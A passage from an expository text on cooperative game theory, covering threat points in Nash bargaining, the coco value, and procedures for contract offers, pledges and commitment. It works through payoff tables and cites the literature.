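This also means that the cost to A of carrying out a threat doesn't affect the result. Suppose harming B cost A $4 more, so that Harm/Keep gave −3 to each. The minmax payoffs would still be 2 and −3, and A would still get $7.50, even though harming B would now hurt her as much as it hurt him. According to *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021), Lloyd Shapley saw this difficulty in his own theory of what a player's position is worth, which started from what players can guarantee themselves. John Harsanyi later fixed it by borrowing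 an idea from Nash.

### Nash's two stages

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash let the players choose the disagreement point themselves. Each player first independently picks a threat, which can be any action or lottery over actions, and must carry it out if talks fail. The payoffs from the two threats become the disagreement point. The players then bargain, and the Nash rule divides the gains over that point.

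A and B can work out in advance how each pair of threats would end. For example, if A threatens to share and B threatens to keep, the disagreement point is (0, 7). They would divide the remaining $3 equally, so A would end up with $1.50 and B with $8.50.

| Final split | B threatens Share | B threatens Keep |
|---|---|---|
| A threatens Share | 5, 5 | 1.5, 8.5 |
| A threatens Keep | 8.5, 1.5 | 5, 5 |
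| A threatens Harm | 10.5, −0.5 | 7, 3 |

Whatever the other player does, A's best threat is Harm and B's is Keep, so the disagreement point is (1, −3). The players can reach a total of $10 instead of −$2, and they split the $12 gain equally, which leaves A with $7 and B with $3. To get there, both share and B pays A $2. A never harms B.

Every cell in the table adds up to 10, so A and B have directly opposed interests in the first stage. This is true even when players cannot pay each other and the totals vary, because the second stage always ends on the efficient frontier, where one player can get more only if the other gets less. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, describe the threat stage as strictly competitive for this reason.

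A strictly competitive game cannot have two equilibria with different payoffs. Suppose one equilibrium pair of threats gave A $7 and another gave her $6. Her threat in the first pair must guarantee her at least $7, since otherwise B could gain by changing his. B's threat in the second pair must hold her to at most $6, since otherwise she could gain by changing hers. If A used her threat from the first pair and B used his from the second, she would get at least $7 and at most $6, which is impossible. Nash also proved that an equilibrium always exists.

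This result is much more precise than the commitment folk theorem, under which A could get anything from $2 to $13. The results differ because the players can commit to different things. Under the folk theorem, A can commit to Harm unless B signs a particular contract, such as one in which he gives up $9 of the $10. In Nash's model, she can commit only to what she will do if they reach no agreement at all, and the rule then determines the outcome.

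Nash supported his rule for the second stage with a game in which both players name a demand at the same time, and each gets what they asked for if the two demands are compatible. Binmore (1988) explains in *Social Contract II* that almost any efficient pair of demands is an equilibrium if the players know exactly what is available. If they are slightly unsure, each has to weigh a bigger demand against a bigger risk of getting nothing extra, and the equilibrium ends up close to the Nash outcome.

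### The game of differences

There is a quicker way to get 7 and 3 when players can pay each other. Since only the difference between the disagreement payoffs matters, A wants to make it as large as possible and B wants to make it as small as possible. Subtracting B's payoff from A's in every cell of the original game gives a new game in which one number describes each outcome:

| A's payoff minus B's | B: Share | B: Keep |
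|---|---|---|
| A: Share | 0 | −7 |
| A: Keep | 7 | 0 |
| A: Harm | 11 | 4 |

A can guarantee a difference of at least 4 by choosing Harm, and B can hold it to 4 by choosing Keep, so the value of this game, *δ*, is 4. Nash's solution gives A ½*s* + ½*δ* = 5 + 2 = 7 and B ½*s* − ½*δ* = 5 − 2 = 3.

The calculation also shows that a threat is profitable in Nash's model only if carrying it out would cost the target more than it would cost the threatener. Compared with keeping, Harm costs A $1 and B $5, and A gains half of the $4 difference by threatening it. If Harm cost her $5 as well, the threat would gain her nothing, whereas under the minmax payoffs she would still gain from it.

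In an example from Kohlberg and Neyman, a threat shifts money between the players even though they have nothing to gain from cooperating. In equilibrium player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 5, and no outcome has a higher total than 6. But player 1 can also take an action that leaves both with nothing. By threatening to take it, player 1 changes the split to 3 each, so player 2 pays 2 just to avoid harm. If player 2 could make the harmful action cost player 1 one unit, the split would be 2.5 for player 1 and 3.5 for player 2.

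### The coco value

Kalai and Kalai call the same solution the cooperative-competitive (coco) value. They split every game into two parts. In the cooperative part, both players receive the average of their payoffs, so they both want the highest total. In the competitive part, each receives half the difference between their own payoff and the other's, so one player's gain is the other's loss. For A and B, the cooperative part is worth (5, 5) and the competitive part (2, −2). Kalai and Kalai (2010), in *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games*, describe the competitive part as a payment from the strategically weaker player to the stronger one.

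A player can have the stronger position without an action like Harm. In one of their examples, two hot-dog vendors choose between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80, and split the customers equally if they choose the same place. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second $1. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. They would earn the most in total, $680, if the second vendor went to the airport. The coco value gives them $440 and $240, so the first vendor pays the second $160 to move. Each vendor's best threat is to go to the beach, which they would do anyway, so using the equilibrium as the outcome without agreement gives the same division of the money.

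Kalai and Kalai show that the coco value is the only solution with five properties:

- Pareto optimality: the players reach the highest possible total.
- Payoff dominance: a player who gets more than the other in every cell also gets more in the solution.
- Shift invariance: adding a constant to one player's payoffs in every cell adds the same constant to that player's result.
- Redundant mixed strategies: adding an action that is equivalent to a lottery over existing actions changes nothing.
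- Monotonicity in strategies: giving a player an extra action never lowers that player's result.

These properties lead to $7 for A and $3 for B. If B is given an extra action, Settle, that yields (7, 3) whatever A does, B cannot lose, by monotonicity. The highest total is still $10, so A cannot gain. If A then loses all her actions except Harm, she cannot gain from that either, again by monotonicity. Three outcomes remain, (6, −5), (1, −3) and (7, 3), and in each of them A gets at least $4 more than B. Payoff dominance and shift invariance then require that she get at least $4 more in the solution, which means at least $7 of the $10. Neither change could have helped her, so she must also get at least $7 in the original game. The same argument, with Settle given to A and B left with only Keep, shows that B must get at least $3.

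This argument depends mostly on monotonicity. Treutlein reports that Nash's axioms for threats include the same requirement. Nash added that, for either player, one can always restrict both players to a single threat each without making that player better off. For example, restricting A to Harm and B to Keep leaves the result at 7 and 3.

With more players, any group can threaten the rest. Kohlberg and Neyman let *δ*(*S*) be the value of a contest between a group *S* and everyone else, in which each side tries to maximise its own total minus the other side's. To find what a player's position is worth, they average *δ*(*S*) over the groups of each size that include the player, and then average across sizes. Suppose a bystander, C, joins A and B but gets nothing and affects nothing. For A alone, *δ* is 4. For the pairs that include her, it is 10 with B and 4 with C, an average of 7. For all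 three players, it is 10. The average of 4, 7 and 10 is 7, so A gets $7, as she did before C joined. The same method gives B $3 and C nothing.

Kohlberg and Neyman derive this formula from efficiency, symmetry, additivity across unrelated games, a rule that a bystander like C gets nothing, and a new axiom of balanced threats. This last axiom requires that everyone get zero if *δ*(*S*) is zero for every group, including the group of all players. Kohlberg and Neyman consider payoff dominance unreasonable for more than two players. *On the difficulty of extending the coco value to games with more than two players* (2019) also shows that the five axioms of Kalai and Kalai contradict each other in larger games when combined with a mild condition on dummy players.

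### Whether the power to harm should count

The 7–3 split seems reasonable as a description of bargaining power if A can bind herself. B then loses $3 if he refuses, and a prediction that left this out would probably be wrong. Kohlberg and Neyman apply their value to a public official who can grant or refuse building permits. In the simplest case, a permit is worth $100 to a builder and refusing it costs the official nothing. The formula then gives the official $50, which may be a decent estimate of the bribe, but few people would call it a fair fee.

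Binmore insists that these two questions are separate. In his view, the Nash rule has no ethical merit, because ethical decisions require the comparisons between people that the rule avoids. The rule predicts what self-interested bargainers would do under ideal conditions, and whether anyone likes the prediction is irrelevant.

The prediction is much less clearly accurate when people have difficulty binding themselves. Harming B costs A a dollar, so she would regret her threat as soon as she had to carry it out. Nash's players must carry out their threats, but real people can often back down. Binmore points out that people can announce a commitment without making one, and that anyone who relies on threats has to explain why they are credible. If B expects A to back down, the disagreement point returns to (2, 2) and the split to 5 and 5.

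Conditional commitments can provide the missing enforcement, at least when a contract or program takes effect without A's further consent. Repetition may also help: in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) extend Nash's reasoning to players who meet repeatedly and can sign contracts, and find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there. Models with a small chance that either bargainer is stubborn also support Nash's answer.

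Even a perfectly enforceable threat carries a risk of breakdown, which Nash's model leaves out because its second stage always ends in agreement. If A commits to Harm, she gets $7 if B agrees and $1 if he doesn't. This is better than a certain $5 only if she thinks the chance of a breakdown is below one third.

An arbitrator or a trading platform might have two reasons to adopt the 7–3 split. First, Kalai and Kalai argue that it is natural for an arbitrator to reward players for revealing more options, or at least not to punish them, because more options can raise the total. Second, if A could get $7 by making threats elsewhere, she may refuse to use a platform that gives her $5.

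The first argument works well for options that create something, but Harm creates nothing, since the highest total is $10 with or without it. Under the coco value, A would still pay up to $2 to acquire the ability to harm B, and B would pay up to $2 to stop her, and all of this spending would be wasted. The coco value also doesn't guarantee B what he would have had without commitments. If harming him left him with −$7 instead of −$3, A would get $9 and B would get $1. The same thing can happen when payments are impossible. In an example from Treutlein, both players get 3 in equilibrium, but one can threaten an action that would leave the other with −3. The Nash rule then gives the threatened player only 2.5.

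Philosophers have disagreed about what should count as the outcome without agreement since they first took up the theory. Richard Braithwaite used Nash's bargaining problem in a 1954 lecture to argue for a particular fair division (*Game Theory and Ethics*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021). John Rawls held that dividing things according to "threat advantage" cannot be the basis of political justice (quoted in Otsuka, *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, 2025). He thought that a fair agreement has to remove bargaining advantages that come from historical accident. He was writing about the basic structure of a society, so someone could accept his view there and still let two companies bargain as hard as they like. David Gauthier took an intermediate position, that people may bargain from what they have but not from what they gained by coercing each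 other.

Starting from the equilibrium instead would give A no reward for acquiring Harm, but it would create a different bad incentive. In the version of Chicken where a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5 and the one who swerves gets 1, a driver who locks the steering wheel beforehand leaves only one equilibrium, in which the other driver swerves. A rule that starts from the equilibrium lets the locked driver keep the 5. If the drivers can pay each other, the coco value gives the locked driver only 3, because the other can threaten to crash. So a platform that ignores threats altogether may reward players for giving up their own options.

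Harm is an easier case than the locked steering wheel, because A would use it only to influence B. For such actions, the equilibrium seems the better standard, and 7–3 seems better read as a warning about what happens when A can bind herself and B has no defence. Treutlein suggests that rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion and should then not treat the threatened outcome as the disagreement point. If A knew before committing that B would refuse, threatening Harm could only cost her money. Some newer bargaining rules are meant to make use of this.

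## Setting up how contract offers are made

Even if A and B agree on what happens without a deal, the way they make each other offers could keep them from reaching any efficient outcome. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people who can bargain without cost should reach an efficient outcome by contract. Jackson and Wilkie examine this idea in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2000), using a model where contracting is as easy as possible. Everyone knows all the payoffs, contracts cost nothing to write, and a court can enforce them. Both players announce binding offers at the same time, promising payments that depend on the actions both take. The offers become public, and the players then choose their actions.

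Coase's idea works when only one player's action affects the other. Suppose a steel mill's smoke costs a laundry $30, and the mill could prevent it for $10. The laundry offers $10, or a cent more, and the mill cleans up. This is efficient, but the laundry keeps nearly all of the $20 gain because it has no reason to offer more. The argument can fail when each player's action affects the other and both can make offers.

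### Why the obvious offers fail

In the main example from Jackson and Wilkie, two people can each contribute one unit to a public good, at a cost of 5. The first unit is worth 4 to each of them and the second is worth 3. If both contribute, each gets 4 + 3 − 5 = 2. If only one does, the contributor gets −1 and the other gets 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without offers neither contributes.

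If player 1 contributes, player 2 gains 2 by not contributing, and player 1 loses 3 as a result. So it seems worthwhile for player 1 to offer player 2 a payment of 2 in return for a contribution, and for player 2 to make player 1 the same offer.

| Player 1, player 2 | No offers | Each offers 2 for the other's contribution | Player 1 switches to another offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute, contribute | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1.8, 2.2 |
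| Contribute, don't | −1, 4 | 1, 2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| Don't, contribute | 4, −1 | 2, 1 | 2.9, 0.1 |
| Don't, don't | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

With these offers, neither player gains by withholding a contribution, so both contributing is an equilibrium of the second stage. But player 1 can do better by changing her offer. In the last column, player 2 still offers 2 for player 1's contribution, while player 1 offers 1.1 for every unit that anyone contributes, including her own. She is now better off not contributing, whatever player 2 does. Player 2 then gets 0.1 if he contributes and 0 if he doesn't, so he contributes. Player 1 ends up with 2.9 instead of 2, and the total payoff falls from 4 to 3.

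Her promise to pay player 2 if she contributes cancels part of what he offered her for contributing, so he can be sure that she will not contribute. Since he could do the same to her, the mutual offers of 2 are not an equilibrium of the whole game. Jackson and Wilkie find that in every equilibrium here, players choose their offers at random and the outcome is inefficient.

Earlier models of matching donations reached efficient outcomes, but they allowed only certain payments, such as payments in proportion to what the other player contributes. A platform could impose a similar restriction, but players would have a reason to get around it. Jackson and Wilkie point out that the offer that undermines efficiency, "I will match any contributions", is at least as common as "I will match the contributions made by other people."

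### What each player could get as the only one making offers

The theorem behind this example uses what Jackson and Wilkie call a player's solo payoff, which is the most she could secure if only she could make offers, assuming the players then end up in the equilibrium that is worst for her. In the public-good game, player 1 could offer slightly more than 1 for player 2's contribution and contribute nothing herself. This would give her almost 3, so both solo payoffs are 3.

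Jackson and Wilkie prove that an equilibrium of a two-player game survives when players can make offers if and only if it gives both players at least their solo payoffs. If it gave a player less, that player could promise to hand back whatever the other had offered and add the offer they would have made alone. The same condition is necessary for any other outcome that players could reach without randomising their offers, though the exact condition also accounts for the payments needed to sustain the outcome. In the public-good game, the solo payoffs add up to 6 but the players can get at most 4 in total, so no efficient outcome meets the condition.

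Offers can even destroy an efficient equilibrium that the players already had:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |

Up/Left is an equilibrium and gives the highest total payoff. But player 1, who chooses the row, can promise to pay player 2 a large sum if she herself plays Up or Down, and a small sum if they play Middle/Centre. She will then play Middle, he will play Centre, and she will get almost 3. Player 2 can make similar promises to reach Down/Right. Both solo payoffs are 3, so no equilibrium of the original game survives, including Up/Left.

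The theorem gives A and B a much better result. If only A made offers, she would keep and offer B slightly more than $2 to share, leaving her with almost $5. B could do the same to her if only he made offers. These payoffs add up to $10, and Share/Share is the only outcome that gives each player $5. To support it, each promises to pay the other $2 if they keep while the other shares, and A also promises to pay B $1 if she harms him while he shares. They never have to make these payments because both of them share.

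This procedure leads to only one split between A and B, whereas under the folk theorem A could get anything from $2 to $13. Harming B gains A nothing here, because she can promise only money and has to choose her action before seeing what B does. To back an offer with a threat of harm, she would need to be able to commit to an action that depends on whether B refuses.

However, a small change in the payoffs can undo this result. If a player who kept while the other shared got $8 instead of $7, both solo payoffs would be $6, and no split of $10 could give both players that much. In a symmetric prisoner's dilemma, players keep cooperating only if it pays each of them at least as much as defecting and compensating the other for cooperating alone.

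For two firms, whether offers can support the highest joint profit also depends on the form of competition. Suppose the price is 10 minus total output and production costs nothing. If the firms choose quantities, they can earn at most 25 together. But either firm could pay the other 4 to produce nothing, sell 6 units at a price of 4, and keep 20. Each firm would therefore need at least 20 to forgo this option, and together they can't earn 40, so offers cannot support the joint maximum. If the firms compete on price instead, Jackson and Wilkie show that offers can support an equal split of the monopoly profit. "Efficient" here refers only to the firms' joint profit, and their customers would prefer that the offers fail.

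### Adding a third party

With three or more players, Jackson and Wilkie get nearly the opposite result. Players can still support every equilibrium in which nobody randomises, as well as any combination of actions that gives everyone at least as much as one of these equilibria.

The difference between two and three players comes from how easily one player can undo another's promise. Suppose player 1 promises to pay each of the others a large sum *M* if she herself takes a certain action. If there is only one other player, he can cancel the effect by promising to return *M*. If there are two, either of them would have to pay her 2*M* to cancel it while receiving only *M*, so her promise works as a real commitment.

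The third player could be an outsider with no stake in the game, such as an escrow agent who takes no action and receives money only if someone breaks a promise. With this agent, A and B could support $5 each in equilibrium, even in the version where keeping against a sharer pays $8. But Keep/Keep would also remain an equilibrium, so an efficient outcome would be possible but not guaranteed.

An escrow agent also has to be honest. Jackson and Wilkie note that any group containing all but one of the players could still undo the remaining player's promises, so if B and the agent acted together, the old problem would return.

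### Alternating offers and unanimous approval

Letting the players take turns making offers is a smaller change. Jackson and Wilkie expect it to make little difference, because a player who can respond to the other's latest offer can still secure the solo payoff. *Alternate contracts for side payments*, however, finds that in two-player games alternating offers preserve more efficiency of a certain type than simultaneous offers do. This result concerns efficient outcomes that were already equilibria, so it may help in games like the one with Up and Left. It does not cover the public-good game, where both players contributing was never an equilibrium.

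Jackson and Wilkie describe a 1985 model by Ehud Kalai and Dov Samet in which players vote on a binding agreement that needs unanimous approval. Given enough rounds, they reach an efficient agreement. Because the agreement can specify how everyone will act, players don't need payments to make cooperation worthwhile. The proof requires a finite list of possible agreements, so it doesn't cover payments that can be any amount. Limiting payments to whole cents and setting a maximum should make the list finite, although it could be enormous.

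Geffner and colleagues consider a simpler form of approval, in which players make their offers and then vote on whether to keep them. A single vote against voids all the offers. They use a game in which each player can stay or move:

| | Player 2: Stay | Player 2: Move |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: Stay | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1: Move | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

The total payoff is highest when both players move, but player 2 would lose from this. Without a vote, player 1 could offer just 1. If player 1 moves, player 2 would then get −2 whether it moves or stays, so both moving would be an equilibrium that leaves player 2 worse off than before. With a vote, the players can support an offer of 6, which gives player 1 a payoff of 4 and player 2 a payoff of 3. If player 1 offers anything else, both vote to void it and stay.

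A vote of this kind can support every division of the highest total payoff that leaves both players better off than in an equilibrium. Geffner and colleagues consider such a vote unrealistic because it lets players cancel one another's binding contracts. The players could write offers that lapse unless approved, but a player who wanted to manipulate the game would leave that clause out. A court or platform would therefore have to refuse to enforce any offer that lacks the clause.

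Jackson and Wilkie also suggest a contract that forbids all further contracts between the same players. The players could instead agree to split the total payoff equally whatever happens. In the public-good game, each would then get 2 if both contributed, 1.5 if only one did and 0 if neither did, so both would want to contribute. An unequal split in fixed proportions would work too. The players still have to agree on the proportions, and each can threaten to go back to making offers alone.

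### Letting one player propose

The outcome depends heavily on whether a single proposer can commit only herself or can propose a contract for everyone. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies a leader who commits to an action, or a lottery over actions, and to payments that depend on the outcome. The other player sees the commitment and responds. If A were the leader, she would commit to keeping and pay B $2 to share. She would get $5 and B would get $2, so they would waste $3 of the available $10.

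In an example from Sauerberg and Oesterheld, the leader's gain is much smaller than the harm to the other player.

| | Follower: Left | Follower: Middle | Follower: Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader: Top | −1, 0 | −1, −2 | −1, 0 |
| Leader: Bottom | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 1 |

Without commitments, the players end up at Bottom/Middle, with 0 for the leader and 2 for the follower. The leader does best by committing to play Top one third of the time and to pay 1 if the outcome is Bottom/Left. All three of the follower's actions then give him ⅔ on average, and if he chooses Left, the leader gets ⅓. Compared with having no commitments, she gains ⅓ and he loses 1⅓, so the total falls from 2 to 1. The leader wastes value by playing Top some of the time in order to make the follower's alternatives less attractive.

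Sauerberg and Oesterheld contrast their model with one by Christoffersen and colleagues for AI agents that learn by trial and error. In that second model, one player proposes payments for everybody, and the others can only accept or reject the proposal. If A were the proposer, she would have both players share and B pay her $3. She would get $8 and B would get $2, the same as he would get at Keep/Keep if he refused. This outcome would be efficient. If B were the proposer, he would get the $8.

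A proposer who can set both sides' payments wants the total to be as large as possible, because she keeps everything above what the other player would get by refusing. This makes the arrangement efficient but very lopsided. A and B could toss a coin for the right to propose, which would give each $5 on average. However, a stubborn responder may refuse $2, and the proposer needs to know the responder's payoffs to get the offer right. With more than two players, someone may also prefer to stay out and benefit from what the others agree to do.

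### Ruling out actions instead of paying

Players who cannot pay each other may still be able to give up some of their own options. A firm can limit its capacity, and a general can burn the bridge behind his troops. *Bilateral Commitment* (Bade, Haeringer and Renou, 2006) studies two players who each choose an action, such as a tax rate, from a continuous range. Both players first commit to narrower ranges, and then each chooses an action within their own.

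This procedure supports many outcomes, including every equilibrium of the original game and every outcome that would occur if one player moved first and the other followed. Two countries that compete for investment by cutting taxes can use it to limit the cuts, even if no international body can punish them for breaking a treaty. But Bade and colleagues prove that the outcomes are generically inefficient, meaning that efficient ones occur only in exceptional cases. Letting the players narrow their ranges in several steps does not change which outcomes they can reach.

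A is better off not giving up any actions, and the same is true of B. If A gives up keeping and harming, B keeps and gets $7. If she gives up only keeping, she will harm him whatever he does, because harming pays her more than sharing.

Giving up actions works better when the players' only difficulty is coordination. Suppose both get 2 if they choose X, both get 1 if they choose Y, and both get nothing if their choices differ. If committing is free, both might commit to Y at the same time, and neither could have gained by doing otherwise. *Coordinating by Not Committing* (Dutta and Ishii, 2013) removes this equilibrium by adding a small cost to every commitment. A player who expects the other to choose Y would now rather avoid the cost and choose Y later.

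In each round of their procedure, a player can permanently drop some actions, give up the right to drop any more, or wait. The commitment stage ends when nobody who can still commit drops anything. Either player could bind herself to X, and the other would follow, so each can secure almost 2. A player will therefore wait only if she expects to get X anyway. Dutta and Ishii prove that pure coordination games like this one can only end in the efficient outcome, if players don't randomise during the commitment stage and the cost is small enough. The players may reach that outcome without committing to anything. The same result holds for the stag hunt, in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but each could more safely catch a hare alone.

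Dutta and Ishii acknowledge that this procedure does not necessarily make outcomes more efficient in other games. In the two kinds of game where it does, the players already agree on which equilibrium is best, so we learn little from it about how to divide a surplus between players who want different things.

### Manager contracts that can change

Players can also commit through managers instead of paying each other directly. Fershtman and colleagues used published contracts to select one efficient outcome, but those contracts had to stay fixed. Merzoni lets two firms renegotiate their contracts once, and finds that this makes cooperation possible but brings back many equilibria.

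In his model, the owners pay their managers according to a mix of revenue and profit, plus a fixed sum that makes the job just worth taking. Suppose that each firm would produce 24 units if contracts couldn't be renegotiated, because each owner wants an aggressive manager, and 15 if the owners maximised their joint profit. With renegotiation, any equal output from 15 to 24 units per firm can be an equilibrium.

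The possibility of renegotiation deters owners from cheating. A manager may accept a contract that is worth taking only if both firms limit their output. If the rival owner then tells her manager to produce more, the price falls and the first manager's pay is no longer enough. He threatens to quit, both firms renegotiate, and they return to 24 units each, so the owner who tried to cheat gains nothing.

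Everyone must see the final contracts before production starts, and if one firm renegotiates, the other must too. Merzoni argues that this is plausible for large companies, whose shareholders often have to ratify executives' contracts. An owner who could secretly change a contract afterwards would want to, and the commitment would be worthless.

Merzoni suggests that the firms would settle on 15 units each, because this is the only symmetric outcome that maximises their joint profit. That seems reasonable for identical firms. If one had lower costs, splitting output equally would no longer be the obvious choice, and the owners might disagree about which equilibrium to aim for.

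### Small pledges over many rounds

Geffner and colleagues designed their 2025 protocol to get the benefits of unanimous approval without letting anyone cancel a binding offer. Their solution is to make each offer too small to do much damage. It works as follows:

1. Each player pledges payments for any of the possible outcomes. A pledge can go to another player or destroy the money. In each round, a player's pledges for any one outcome can add up to at most a fixed cap, *δ*.
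2. The pledges become public and binding, and the payoffs change accordingly.
3. The players vote on whether to continue. If all of them agree, they return to the first step.
4. If anyone votes to stop, the players choose their actions in the game as the pledges have left it.

In the game with Stay and Move, suppose the cap is 1. In each of six rounds, player 1 pledges to pay 1 to player 2 if both move. The payoffs from moving together change from (10, −3) to (9, −2), then (8, −1), and reach (4, 3) after the sixth round. The players then stop making pledges and both move.

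Player 1 prefers to complete all six rounds and get 4, because if she stops early, both players stay and get 0. Moving together is already an equilibrium after the first round and would leave her with 9. But staying also remains an equilibrium, because a player who moves alone loses 2 and no single round of pledges can make up for this.

A and B could use the same method to reach a different split, such as $6 and $4. Suppose the cap is 25 cents per round. B gradually pledges to pay A $1 if both share, and to destroy $3 of his own money if he keeps while she shares. A pledges to destroy $1 of hers if she keeps while he shares. After 12 rounds, neither can gain by abandoning Share/Share. If either departs from the plan before then, they stop pledging and both keep.

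B has to destroy the $3 rather than promise it to A. If he promised it to her, she would get $3 by sharing when he keeps, but only $2 by keeping. Keep/Keep would no longer be an equilibrium, so the players could not use it as the punishment that enforces the plan.

The cap matters for a similar reason. If it were $3, A could use the first round to offer B slightly more than $2 for sharing, stop the process, and then choose to keep. She would get almost $5, as she would if only she could make offers, and the players could no longer support splits that give her less. A cap of 25 cents prevents her from changing B's behaviour before he can react.

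The main theorem covers any finite game with a non-degenerate equilibrium. For every division of the highest total payoff that all players strictly prefer to that equilibrium, there is a positive cap under which the protocol has a subgame perfect equilibrium with those payoffs. If players can only destroy money, a second theorem shows that they can reach any outcome of the original game that is strictly better for all of them than some equilibrium. Such an outcome may not exist, and if it does, it may not have the highest total payoff.

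"Non-degenerate" means roughly that small changes in the payoffs move the equilibrium only slightly. Every action a player doesn't use must be strictly worse for them than the ones they do use, and the conditions that determine the players' probabilities must have a unique solution. Most equilibria are non-degenerate. Keep/Keep is, because each player would lose at least $1 by doing anything else.

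A game from Geffner and colleagues shows what can go wrong otherwise:

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B | Player 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: A | 5, 5 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: B | 5, 0 | 9, 2 | 7, 1 |
| Player 1: C | 0, 0 | 1, 7 | 6, 6 |

Both players prefer C/C to the equilibrium at A/A, but at A/A each is indifferent between A and B. Player 1 can pledge to destroy a tiny amount if both choose A, and to pay player 2 a tiny amount if player 1 chooses A and player 2 chooses B. However low the cap is, one round of these pledges is enough to make B/B the only equilibrium. If player 1 then stops the process, she gets 9 and player 2 gets 2, down from 5.

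A suitable cap may be hard to choose in practice, because the theorem guarantees that one exists but gives no simple formula for it. A lower cap also requires more rounds. The number of rounds is proportional to the number of players, the largest payoff and the largest number of actions available to any player, and inversely proportional to the cap. This is probably not a serious obstacle for computer programs, but it could be for people who have to sign a new contract in every round.

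The protocol also doesn't determine which efficient outcome the players reach. A and B could use it to reach $6 and $4, $4 and $6, or $7.99 and $2.01, with a different schedule of pledges for each. An inefficient result is also possible, although Geffner and colleagues argue that it cannot be far from an equilibrium of the original game, because any player can stop after the first round. The players therefore need a rule for selecting an outcome before they write the schedule. If they start on different schedules, each will look like a defector to the other, and the process will end almost immediately.

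Simultaneous offers gave A and B a single efficient split, but only because their payoffs happened to fit. Pledging in small steps works for far more games by making many more splits possible.

| Procedure | Efficient? | One outcome or many? | Who is favoured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous payment offers, two players | In some games only | One split for A and B; none without randomising in some games | The player who could get more as the only one making offers |
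| The same, with a third party or more players | Possible, but inefficient equilibria also survive | Many | Nobody in particular |
| Alternating offers | More often than with simultaneous offers | Depends on the game | Depends on the game |
| Unanimous approval | Yes, under Kalai and Samet's assumptions; possible with a vote to void offers | Many with a vote to void offers | Left open |
| One player commits to an action and payments | Not always | Usually one | The leader |
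| One player proposes the whole contract | Yes, if the proposer knows the payoffs | Usually one | The proposer |
| Commitment to sets of actions | Generically not | Many | Depends on the equilibrium |
| Costly step-by-step commitment | Yes in coordination games and stag hunts | One in those games | Both players |
| Renegotiable manager contracts | Possible, for the firms | Many | Both owners, at their customers' expense |
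| Small pledges over many rounds | Possible from any non-degenerate equilibrium that leaves room for everyone to gain | Many | Whoever the agreed schedule favours |

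## Handling demands that cannot both be met

A procedure for making offers works only if the players are still free to agree. If A has already bound herself to accept no less than $7 of the $10, and B has bound himself to accept no less than $5, no procedure can satisfy them both. They lose the whole gain from cooperating, although each would have preferred many of the possible splits to no deal.

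### Why players tie their own hands

Schelling (1956) explained in *An Essay on Bargaining* why sensible people take this risk. When two people bargain over a price, there is usually a range of prices that both prefer to no sale. Each would accept any price in the range rather than lose the sale, and each knows this about the other, so neither has a reason to stop at any particular price. A bargainer who visibly gives up the freedom to make further concessions can end the bargaining at a price they choose.

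Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in total, so the seller can take $16,000 or keep the house. But the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, threatening otherwise to sell for $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing.

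Real negotiators use less artificial methods. Union officials may persuade their members that the employer can easily pay $2 an hour, so that the officials would lose their jobs if they accepted $1.60. A government may negotiate under a law that its legislature has no time to change.

Both sides can often use these methods, so their commitments may clash. Schelling imagines a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer final. If the players can hear each other, the first to speak wins, because the other can only take the offer or leave it. If they bargain by letter instead, and each offer becomes final when signed, both may sign incompatible offers before either letter arrives. There is then no sale, even if each knows exactly what the other would have accepted. A player known to be out of reach has an advantage here, because news of the other's commitment cannot reach them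 in time to stop them from making their own.

### When fairness rules clash

According to Schelling, a convincing commitment usually rests on a principle. A union would struggle to persuade anyone that it will never go below $2.07½ an hour, because a slightly lower figure would do just as well. It can more easily commit to a cost-of-living formula that happens to give $2.07½, and retreating would then discredit the formula too.

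Selection rules are principles of this kind. On the frontier from (0, 6) through (6, 4) to (10, 0), suppose A sincerely believes that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is fair and insists on the 6.25 it gives her. B believes just as sincerely in the egalitarian rule and insists on the 4.5 it gives him. If A gets 6.25, B can get at most 3.75, so their demands cannot both be met and both get 0.

Each would have lost much less by giving way. Suppose that each can either insist or be flexible, and that two flexible players toss a coin between the two rules:

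| | B: Insist | B: Be flexible |
|---|---|---|
| A: Insist | 0, 0 | 6.25, 3.75 |
| A: Be flexible | 4.5, 4.5 | 5.375, 4.125 |

If A insists, she gains only 0.875 when B is flexible and loses 4.5 when he insists too. Insisting is therefore worthwhile for her only if she thinks the chance that B will insist is below about 16%, and the corresponding limit for B is about 9%. In the equilibrium where both randomise, A insists about 9% of the time and B about 16%, so they clash in only 1.5% of cases. Players who care only about their payoffs might therefore do quite well, unless both are overconfident that the other will be flexible, but two players who treat their rule as a matter of principle will clash every time.

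In such cases, Schelling advises helping the other side find an excuse, a new reading of their principle that lets them give ground without abandoning it. A's share under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule falls if her best possible payoff is lower, so B could argue that she could never have got more than 8. Under her own rule, he would then get about 4.15 instead of 3.75, closing roughly half of the gap to the 4.5 he demands. A could reply that B's idea of equal payoffs depends on the units in which he measures his own payoff.

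### Commitments that may turn out to be weak

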